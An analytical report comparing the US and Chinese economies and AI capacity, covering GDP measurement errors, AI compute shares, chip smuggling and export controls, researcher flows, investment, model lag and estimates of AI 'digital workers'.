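The Fed test cannot detect steady exaggeration, because Barcelona and colleagues take the long-run trend from official GDP and use the other series only for movements around it. If officials overstated growth by one percentage point every year, the indicator would be one point too high as well. The test can detect departures from the trend, so it is evidence against a large hidden slump since 2020, such as the contraction Rhodium estimated for 2022.

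The San Francisco Fed's China Cyclical Activity Tracker, or China CAT, has the same limit. It is better at measuring short-term swings than detecting systematic bias, according to VoxChina's *Verifying China's COVID-19 Recovery Using the FRBSF China CAT*. The Fed's *How Severe Is China's Slowdown?* explains that the tracker combines eight indicators, including electricity use, rail freight and retail sales, after removing the trend from each. Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2019), in *Is China Fudging its GDP Figures?*, chose these indicators for how well they matched exports to China as reported by its trading partners, which Chinese officials cannot alter. As of July 2026, the tracker showed slower growth than the official figures up to at least the end of 2025, according to Econbrowser's *Catching up with the news overseas, China downside surprise* (2026).

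BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, recalculates Chinese growth with alternative price indexes. Its estimate for 2025 was about one percentage point below the official rate, according to Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives*. For the second quarter of 2026, BOFIT's *China's GDP growth slows in second quarter* (2026) estimates growth at 3.1%, compared with the official 4.3%, though its range of 1.2% to 4.7% includes the official figure.

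| Test | Period | Estimated overstatement of annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, tax records | 2010–16 | 1.8 points |
| Martinez, night lights in all autocracies | 1992–2013 | 1.3 points, if applied to a reported 5% |
| Clark and colleagues, night lights in China | from 2012 | none |
| Barcelona and colleagues, many indicators | 2020–24 | none, but cannot detect a constant bias |
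| BOFIT, alternative prices | 2025 | about 1 point |
| Rosen and colleagues, spending | 2025 | 2.0 to 2.5 points |

An overstatement of about one point a year is a reasonable middle estimate. Two points or more would be hard to reconcile with the Fed's results unless the official trend is badly wrong.

### How a small error compounds

If China reports 5% growth every year and true growth is 4%, official GDP after ten years is too high by a factor of

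(1.05 ÷ 1.04)¹⁰ ≈ 1.10

or 10%. The table applies errors of different sizes to China's GDP at PPP, which official data put at 137% of America's in 2026.

| Annual overstatement | GDP too high after ten years | Corrected GDP relative to the US | Years of error needed to erase China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% | 124% | 33 |
| 1.3 points | 13% | 121% | 25 |
| 2 points | 21% | 113% | 16 |
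| 2.5 points | 27% | 107% | 13 |

These corrections assume that officials exaggerate output in yuan. Errors in the deflator matter less for estimates of the economy's size. They make no difference at market exchange rates, because the conversion starts from nominal GDP, and only errors since 2021 matter at PPP, because the World Bank measured Chinese prices directly in its survey that year.

Official figures may understate the level of Chinese GDP for other reasons. Economic censuses regularly find service firms that the annual surveys missed, and the 2023 census raised that year's GDP by 2.7%. *Broken Abacus*, a 2015 Rhodium study, estimated that the economy was 13% to 16% larger in 2008 than official figures showed, partly because statisticians undervalued housing services. China can therefore overstate its growth for years and still report a level of GDP that is close to correct.

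Exaggerated growth has a larger effect on projections. If China's productivity grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than America's, the gap in output per worker would halve in 32 years. If official figures overstate China's growth by one point, the lead is only 1.5 points and halving the gap would take 53 years.

### Why most of Nvidia's value is missing from US GDP

Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States but owns no factories. In Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), a report published in August, the research group traces a chip through the accounts with illustrative prices:

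1. Nvidia pays TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and other foreign contractors $10,000 to make and package a chip.
2. While the chip is still abroad, Nvidia sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. Nothing leaves the United States, so customs officers record no export of goods. TSMC does not pay Nvidia for the design, so there is no export of intellectual property either.
3. The server maker builds the chip into a server and sells it to an American data-centre owner for $50,000. Customs officers record an import of $50,000.

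Nvidia has added $30,000 of value, the difference between the $40,000 it received and the $10,000 it paid. GDP should include that amount, but the standard calculation adds up domestic spending and exports and subtracts imports:

| | Correct | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic spending | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Contribution to GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

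The same $30,000 is missing if the server goes to a data centre in another country. In that case the United States records no spending or import, and still records no export. GDP includes Nvidia's spending on chip design as investment in research, but leaves out the income that the design later earns.

Epoch AI looked for the missing value in every export category where it might appear. One category covers goods that American firms buy and resell abroad unchanged, which excludes Nvidia's chips because contractors package them before resale. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, confirmed that it has no data on such sales. Taiwan's accounts correctly leave out Nvidia's profit, so the value is missing from world GDP too.

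Most American companies that manufacture abroad don't cause this problem. Apple, for example, usually imports iPhones at the price it paid the contractor and adds its markup inside the United States. When it sells abroad, its foreign subsidiaries pay the parent company for intellectual property, and those payments count as US exports.

Epoch AI estimated the size of the gap from the operating profit that Nvidia books in the United States. In 2025 this profit averaged about $30 billion a quarter, or roughly 0.4% of GDP over the year. Because it has grown quickly, leaving it out has lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The proxy is rough because some chips may enter the country at cost, which would cause no error.

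If Nvidia's profit kept growing at the same exponential rate, the error would approach two percentage points a year by the end of 2028. Its US profit would then have to be rising by about $600 billion a year, so the figure is more a warning than a forecast.

International guidelines already call for counting Nvidia's foreign sales as American exports. The BEA considered doing so in 2014 but dropped the idea, partly because the data were hard to collect. Critics also objected that counting goods made overseas as American exports would undermine efforts to promote domestic manufacturing. The guidelines became more explicit in 2025, but the BEA took five years to adopt the previous update.

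Another official measure, gross domestic income, adds up wages, profits and taxes, so it includes Nvidia's earnings. In theory it equals GDP, but in the first quarter of 2026 it was 0.9% lower, even with Nvidia included, so the Nvidia gap is smaller than other errors in the accounts.

### How much AI the United States produces

The Nvidia gap concerns the sale of chips. The output of the data centres that run them is a separate measurement problem, which Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, address. They imagine that all American AI sits on an island that buys electricity and labour from the mainland, sells AI services to it, and invests in training new models. The island's GDP in 2025 was

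training $110 billion + AI services $164 billion − electricity $12 billion − labour $11 billion ≈ $251 billion

or about 0.8% of US GDP. It was $102 billion in 2024.

To reach these figures, Korinek and McKelvey estimated computing capacity from electricity use and valued it at chip rental prices, which gave $219 billion of computing in 2025. They assumed that half went to training and research and half to inference (running finished models for users), and that AI services were worth 1.5 times the cost of inference.

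Adding the $251 billion to US GDP would count it twice, because much of it is already included under software, cloud computing and research, and the rest is an input whose value is included in other companies' products. GDP may still miss the improvement in quality.

To adjust for quality, Korinek and McKelvey used prices from OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. For each level of benchmark performance, they tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached it. The price per token fell by about 97% a year, so each year a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens at the same level of performance. But models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as many answers.

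| 2025 compared with 2024 | Growth before quality adjustment | Efficiency gain | Quality-adjusted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | spending × 2.4 | × 16 | × 39 |
| Training | computing × 3.1 | × 2.8 | × 8.9 |
| Average of the two | | | × 24 |

A 24-fold rise is growth of about 2,300%. Spending rose only 2.4-fold, so the remaining tenfold increase comes from cheaper computing and better algorithms.

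### Whether a quality-adjusted token is a fair unit

The raw number of tokens is a poor measure of output. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* points out that a million tokens can yield a useful legal document or nothing of value. A wordier model also produces more tokens without doing more work. Holding benchmark performance constant and adjusting for longer answers removes much of this problem.

The adjusted unit is still closer to measuring what AI can do than what it is worth. If the price of an answer of last year's quality falls by 94%, users don't gain 16 times as much, because they had already bought the answers they valued most. The economics blog Conversable Economist makes this objection to quality adjustment in general, which tracks improvements in the product even though buyers may care less about each further improvement.

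The price of the cheapest model on one marketplace may also be a poor measure of what most customers pay, since many companies prefer a leading model at a higher price. There is an opposite error because the index includes a new top level of performance only a month after its release, which leaves out the benefit of being able to do something for the first time.

The effect on GDP depends heavily on which year's prices statisticians use, just as comparisons between countries depend on which country's prices they use. Counting the growth in quality-adjusted AI GDP in full would have added about nine percentage points to US growth in 2025 at 2024 prices, but less than one point at 2025 prices. Korinek and McKelvey put the upper bound on the missing growth at two points in 2024 and four in 2025. The true figure is probably a small fraction of that, because businesses had not yet turned most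 of the extra capability into products that people buy.

A better unit would be a task completed to a given standard, such as a correct tax return, valued at what customers pay for it. Statisticians could then compare AI with human work directly. They lack the data to do this for most services, so they usually divide total sales by a price index that hardly reflects gains in productivity. If a family pays a few cents for an AI-drafted will instead of $150 for a lawyer's, GDP may show a fall in legal services even though the family gets the same will.

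SemiAnalysis wrongly extends this argument to business services. It says that GDP falls by $9,990 when a company replaces a $10,000 outside service with $10 of tokens. But because the service is an input, the company's value added rises by $9,990 if its sales stay the same. This offsets the supplier's loss, so GDP is unchanged, although the gain appears in a different industry. The missing output is therefore mainly in what households and governments buy.

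### Could the errors change the ranking?

The table shows how each error would change China's GDP relative to America's in 2026 if it were the only one.

| Correction | Direction of the official error | Rough size | At PPP (official: 137%) | At market rates (official: 66%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point of overstated growth a year for ten years | China too large | 10% | 124% | 60% |
| Rhodium's growth rates for 2022–26 | China too large | 14% | 120% | 58% |
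| Nvidia's missing value | US too small | 0.4% | 136% | 66% |
| Upper bound for AI quality in 2024 and 2025 | US too small | 6% | 129% | no change |

The Rhodium row sets 2022 growth to zero and uses the midpoint of Rhodium's forecast for 2026. It is also based on the assumption that all the excess growth is in nominal output. The AI row overstates the effect because it leaves China's figures unadjusted, though Chinese models have also improved quickly.

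At market exchange rates, the American economy is larger than China's with or without these corrections. Chinese GDP in yuan would have to be about 50% higher than reported to match American GDP, and most of the evidence suggests it is lower than reported.

At PPP, no single correction removes China's lead. Combining the tax-based estimate for 2010–16 with Rhodium's rates for 2022–26 and the Nvidia correction leaves China about 5% ahead. If official figures also overstated growth by one percentage point a year in 2017–21, the two economies would be equal. For that to be true, all these estimates would have to be right and official figures could not have missed any Chinese output elsewhere, which is unlikely. If official figures overstated growth by one percentage point a year for ten years, which is more plausible, Chinese output per worker at PPP in 2026 would be about 28% of the American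 level instead of 31%, still above the break-even level of 23%.

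## AI development: computing power, researchers and money

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and its two leading AI start-ups earn about ten times as much from AI as China's top six firms. China educates more of the world's top AI researchers, but many of them work in the United States. Even so, the best Chinese models are about three to nine months behind the best public American ones.

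| | United States | China | US relative to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% of the world total | about 10% | 7 times |
| Top AI researchers by country of first degree, 2022 | 18% | 47% | 0.4 times |
| Top AI researchers by country of work, 2022 | 42% | 28% | 1.5 times |
| Yearly AI revenue of leading developers, 2026 | $105 billion (two firms) | about $10 billion (six firms) | 10 times |

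### The inputs to AI development

AI developers need compute, skilled people and capital. Researchers think of possible improvements to a model and test them by training small versions. The developer then uses the best methods to train a large model, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. A production function like the one economists use for GDP can describe this work:

research speed = A × C^a × R^b

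Here C is compute, R is the number of researchers, and A is how much progress they make with given resources, including what they learn from other labs. Capital has no separate term because developers spend it on chips and salaries.

Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. That implies that a is about 0.5, so doubling compute would speed up research by roughly 40%. The numbers are rough, but returns must diminish to some degree, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and can't run at the same time.

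Population affects AI development only by supplying researchers, users and tax revenue, and it does not appear in the formula. It is only loosely related to the number of researchers, because so few people do this work that schooling and migration matter more than population size. For example, about 200 people wrote the papers behind the early models of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies.

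Users bring revenue and show developers where their models fail. American companies sell worldwide, so the US population does not limit their number of users. OpenAI has more weekly users than the United States has people. Tax revenue depends on GDP, which already reflects population.

### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI based this estimate on customs records and published it in October 2026. Per person, the United States has about 30 times as much compute as China.

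Two earlier Epoch AI figures for China, 15% and 5%, seem to contradict this one, but they measure different things.

| Date | China's share | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 15% | Known clusters of AI chips in China | Clusters that nobody has reported |
| End of 2025 | just over 5% | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips owned by Chinese companies | Smuggled chips, smaller Chinese brands |
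| October 2026 | about 10% | AI compute delivered since 2022, by country | Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad |

Smuggling explains most of the difference between putting China's share of the world's AI computing power at 5% and putting it at 10%. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This was a quarter of the world total, so the total was about 20 million. China had acquired about 1.2 million legally or from its own factories. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at another 660,000 H100-equivalents, which brings China's total to about 1.9 million, or 9% of the world total.

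China's customs records probably include many of the smuggled chips, because selling them is legal in China and importers have less reason to hide them than exporters do. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

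The 15% figure is older and less complete. Epoch AI compiled it from public information about individual sites, so a few missing clusters in either country could change it noticeably. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese part of the data as a lower bound. China's true share has also probably fallen since Epoch AI compiled the figure. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and American cloud companies have bought most of the new chips.

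Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China. The first method started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were sent to China, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about 90% of these, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI assumed that such reports cover about a quarter of all smuggling and that some of the reported chips never reached China, which gave a median estimate of 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells, which gave 700,000.

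Combining the two methods gives the median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China therefore had between 7% and 14% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Even if China's share was 14%, the United States had about five times as much.

The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that more restricted Nvidia chips reached China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that these chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Judging by planned sites in Epoch AI's cluster database, that is roughly 1.2 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents if most are recent models. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, since Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025 and smuggling seems to have grown in 2026.

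Part of the SemiAnalysis evidence, the gap between Chinese and Taiwanese trade figures, is weaker than it looks. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports shipping to China. But China records where a server was made and Taiwan records its first destination, so any server that passes through a third country widens the gap, even if the trade is legal. Prices are better evidence, because the average server that reached China from Malaysia or Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for an ordinary server.

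#### Rented compute

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure would add about a third to the compute inside China. The high figure, an extreme upper bound, is close to half of all the AI compute sold since 2022.

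The location of computing power doesn't always show who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. But rented computing power matters less in a crisis, because the American government can cut it off.

Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents slightly overstates China's capacity relative to that of the United States. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, analysts calculate H100-equivalents from a chip's theoretical peak speed. Huawei's chips run further below their peak than Nvidia's because their software is less mature.

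### Chip production and export controls

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Its chips are also much slower. The average one provides about 0.59 H100-equivalents, compared with 3.9 for Nvidia's. Multiplying the two ratios gives Huawei's output of compute relative to Nvidia's:

(1.5 ÷ 5.9) × (0.59 ÷ 3.9) ≈ 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 4%

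Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world had at the end of 2025. Huawei will produce about 0.9 million. China's share of world compute will therefore shrink unless the country imports or smuggles much more than before.

The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese factories can make enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Half of the chips use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as China makes in 2028, its output would still be 11% of Nvidia's.

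Processors are the next obstacle for China. American export controls stop SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the process TSMC in Taiwan uses for Nvidia's new chips. Huawei plans to make up for this by putting more silicon in each chip and linking more chips together.

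*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, reaches a similar result. It uses the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

These estimates leave out smaller Chinese chip designers such as Cambricon, so they understate China's total production. But these firms need the same scarce memory as Huawei and mostly the same factories, and they would have to produce several times as much as Huawei to change the conclusion.

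#### How the controls have changed

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a slower chip that met the new limits. David Feith, who favours strict controls, told Congress that the government blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and in December also approved the much faster H200.

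*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the H200 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips to China. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so one million would increase China's end-of-2025 stock by about half.

The Chinese government has also limited its labs' access to American chips. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that China did not immediately approve imports of Nvidia's H200 chips and told its labs to run finished models on Chinese chips. This guarantees customers for Huawei but leaves Chinese labs with less computing power in the meantime.

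In November 2026 the United States moved against rented compute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the chip controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists two main changes:

- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.
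- They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

The rule took effect on 19 November, so its results are not yet clear. Nanos and colleagues write that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips. They add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

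The American lead also depends on foreign factories. TSMC makes most of the chips in the world's AI data centres, so a war or blockade around Taiwan would cut off most of the United States' supply of new AI chips. China would lose fewer, since it already gets few from TSMC.

### Researchers by origin and workplace

China produced 3.57 million science and engineering graduates in 2020 and the United States produced 820,000, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. China's total was 4.4 times as large, which is also the ratio of the two countries' workforces. In 2021 the centre projected that Chinese universities would award about 77,000 doctorates in these fields in 2025, compared with 40,000 in the United States, where many of the students are foreign.

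Most of these graduates never work on AI, so counts of published researchers are more useful. MacroPolo, a US think tank that has since closed, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. It treated them as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers.

| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% |
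| First degree in the US | 20% | 18% |
| Work in the US | 59% | 42% |

China's net loss of talent has shrunk. In 2019 it had educated 29% of these researchers but employed 11%, a net loss of 62% of those it had educated. By 2022 the loss had fallen to 40%. Despite this loss, the number working in China grew much faster than the number working in the United States.

The United States and China also lead a more recent count by The Economist of NeurIPS authors by where they worked in 2025. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's market briefing, reproduces the count. Conference papers are becoming a poorer guide to the best researchers, though, because American labs now keep much of their most valuable work secret.

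Most Chinese researchers who have settled in the United States stay. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still there in 2025. Dan Wang, a scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs attract researchers with higher pay, access to much more compute and talented colleagues. A shortage of chips can therefore also cause China to lose researchers.

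However, China no longer depends on people trained abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. Migration policy could also reduce the American advantage. In September 2025 the US government put a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers, and the next month China introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers.

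### Investment and revenue

American companies invest much more than Chinese ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, most of it for data centres. That is about 2% of US GDP, though some of the money goes abroad. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, plans to spend $53 billion over three years. The American developer Anthropic will soon spend more than twice Alibaba's yearly average. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

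Chinese government spending makes up some of the difference. Bank of America forecast in 2025 that China would invest $84 billion to $98 billion in AI that year, with more than half coming from the government. To match American companies' 2026 investment as a share of GDP (2%), China would have to invest about $430 billion at market exchange rates.

Money also buys less compute in China, because the best chips are not for sale there. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and Huawei's best chip perhaps $20,000. Per dollar, the Nvidia chip performs about 3.4 times as many calculations as the Huawei chip, according to Epoch AI. The two chips move data to and from memory at about the same speed per dollar, which often matters more when a model is answering users.

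The United States and China differ even more in AI revenue than in investment. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $105 billion by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI, roughly $10 billion a year, including an estimate of the revenue AI adds to their cloud and advertising businesses.

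Start-ups earn only a small part of the Chinese total. *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic?*, a commentary by the Finnish asset manager Evli, puts the revenue of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI at around a billion dollars. These companies face heavy price competition at home and let anyone download many of their models for free.

Revenue therefore understates how much people use Chinese models. On OpenRouter, these models' share of use rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so the share is probably much lower among large companies. Low revenue still hurts Chinese labs, because American labs use their revenue to pay for the next generation of chips.

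### How far behind Chinese models are

How far Chinese models lag behind American ones depends on the test. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public American models on 3 December 2026. He used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combine many benchmarks. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. Wang's overall estimate is six to nine months.

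Developers' own comparisons tend to be more favorable to their models. In July 2026, Moonshot presented an earlier version, Kimi K3, as comparable to the best American models. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire disputes this and refers to a joint assessment by the American and British governments.

Is a lag this short surprising for a country with about a tenth of the world's compute? A simple calculation suggests that it is not. A developer's progress depends on its "effective compute", the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently its methods use it. If both sides grow at the same rate and have equally good methods, the side with less compute reaches any given level later by

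lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

World compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. Researchers working with Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grows about 9.3-fold a year.

| American advantage in compute | Expected lag |
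|---|---|
| 3.5 times (one leading lab against another) | 7 months |
| 7.2 times (72% of world compute against 10%) | 11 months |
| 9 times (Parrack's national estimate) | 12 months |

The comparison between labs is the most relevant, since no country trains one model on all its chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls constrain a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A Chinese lab can gather enough chips to train one very good model and still have too few to serve many users or test many ideas. An expected lag of seven months is within the observed range of three to nine months.

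So the short lag suggests that Chinese researchers' methods are about as good as those of American researchers. This still needs explaining, because Chinese researchers have less compute for finding better methods. The lag doesn't show that compute is unimportant, or that Chinese researchers are much more productive than American ones.

#### Own research or copied results

Part of the explanation is original work, such as the method DeepSeek designed and published in 2024 to cut the memory a model needs while answering. Scarce chips gave Chinese labs a strong reason to look for such savings. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that limited resources and government priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete on things other than building the most capable model.

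Chinese labs also learn from American ones. A follower knows which approaches worked and can skip most of the failed experiments. It can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

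Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. But Chinese labs have stayed a few months behind, which fits learning from the leaders better than being far more productive, since far more productive labs should sometimes pull ahead. In that case, the lag could grow if American labs protected their models more effectively.

Benchmarks probably understate the gap too. Developers can prepare for well-known tests, and the lag is longer in cybersecurity than on the combined score. Public rankings also leave out unreleased American models. Parrack notes, for example, that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 because of safety concerns. Customers spend ten times as much in total on American models, which also suggests a difference in quality, although the spending gap partly reflects lower prices in China and foreign distrust of Chinese suppliers.

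### Adoption by people and firms

China probably has more AI users than the United States, but a smaller share of its people use AI. Microsoft estimated that 16% of working-age people in China and 28% in the United States used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Applied to people aged 15 to 64, those rates give about 160 million users in China and 63 million in the United States. Microsoft has little data on the use of Chinese apps, so its Chinese figure is probably too low. An official Chinese survey counted 515 million users in June 2025.

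Figures for firms are much harder to compare. The U.S. Census Bureau's business survey showed about 18% of American firms using AI in early 2026, but China publishes no equivalent. A 2024 survey of 1,600 managers for the software company SAS found that 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones used generative AI, though only 19% of Chinese organisations had fully introduced it, compared with 24% of American ones. The survey is now old and covered mainly large organisations.

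The Chinese government is pushing harder for AI adoption. It wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70% of their potential use by 2027. According to Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress, the areas where it wants AI used include scientific research, education and government services. Targets like these encourage local officials to report high adoption whether or not it raises output. China's large manufacturing sector has many uses for AI, but a shortage of chips limits how many firms can run the best models at once.

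### What AI assistance does to the value of researchers

AI now does part of the work of developing AI, which makes compute more valuable relative to the number of researchers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

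Compute then enters the production function twice, once for running experiments and again for running AI that does researchers' work. Suppose China has 2,000 researchers and the United States 1,000, but the United States has seven times as much compute to run AI researchers. If American AI does the work of 3,500 people, Chinese AI does the work of 500. Counting people and AI together, the United States has the equivalent of 4,500 researchers and China 2,500, an American lead of 80% even though China has twice as many human researchers.

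This example treats AI and people as interchangeable, which they are not yet. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and people still choose most of the problems and judge whether the results make sense. If AI cannot do that work, human judgement will limit progress and good researchers will become more valuable. Either way, additional researchers who mainly write code or run routine experiments will become less valuable.

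METR studied only one company, Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. No comparable study of a Chinese lab exists. Chinese labs can also use AI assistants, including their own models, but must run them on the same scarce chips they need for experiments and serving customers.

Faster progress also makes a given lag more serious. If models improve twice as fast, a six-month lag represents as much progress as a one-year lag did before. But the lag in months should shrink somewhat, because followers can speed up too. If methods improve twice as fast everywhere, the expected lag for a lab with 3.5 times less compute falls from seven months to about five.

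China's large supply of graduates will therefore probably help it less in AI than before, while keeping its best researchers will matter more. In MacroPolo's 2022 data, 57% of the top 2% of AI researchers worked in the United States and 12% in China.

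## AI systems as an addition to the workforce

In 2018 the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff wrote in *Will China supplant US hegemony?* that many economists seemed to believe both that China's huge workforce would be a decisive advantage and that robots and AI were about to take most jobs. He asked how both could be true. If machines do most of the production, he argued, extra workers add little but the country must still support them, so a large population could become a burden. He argued that leadership in technology would matter more than the number of workers, and doubted that a government as centralised as China's would achieve it. He also noted that England had dominated much of the world for over a century without being the largest country.

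If running AI systems are counted as extra workers, American labour, weighted for productivity, would overtake Chinese labour once the United States had about 54 million digital workers and China had a seventh as many. The AI chips due by the end of 2027 could probably run that many. But the United States would overtake China only if AI could do roughly a quarter of all work, and China could regain its lead if it obtained enough compute.

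### How to count digital workers

AI models read and write text in tokens, so a simple count is

digital workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens that match one person's workday

In October 2025 Epoch AI applied this method to OpenAI. It estimated that the company used about 480,000 H100-equivalents to run models, enough for 10²⁵ calculations a day. OpenAI's main model at the time, GPT-5, needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures suggested a total in the lower part of that range. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for other software that uses OpenAI's models brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion.

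The number of tokens in a human workday is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. By that measure, OpenAI would have 80 million digital workers. But a token from GPT-5 may accomplish less than a token of human thought. On software tasks that METR had timed, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run only 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

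Combining the two conversion rates gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing computing power by that of a human brain, as some earlier estimates did, would give only about 100,000. The 7 million figure is therefore little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. It also covers only tasks that AI can do, so OpenAI could not have taken over the jobs of 7 million people.

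Speed also complicates the count. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the world total of digital employees in March 2026 at 6.8 million, but estimates that they could write as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. A running AI session can do far more than one person's work in a desk job that consists of writing, but less than one person's work in a job that consists of clicking through menus.

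### How many agents the new chips could run

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises a newer Epoch AI estimate of how many agents could run on all the AI chips that the world's memory makers can supply with memory from 2025 through 2027. An agent here is one continuously running session of a leading model. Epoch AI calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips the projected supply of high-bandwidth memory could equip, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run.

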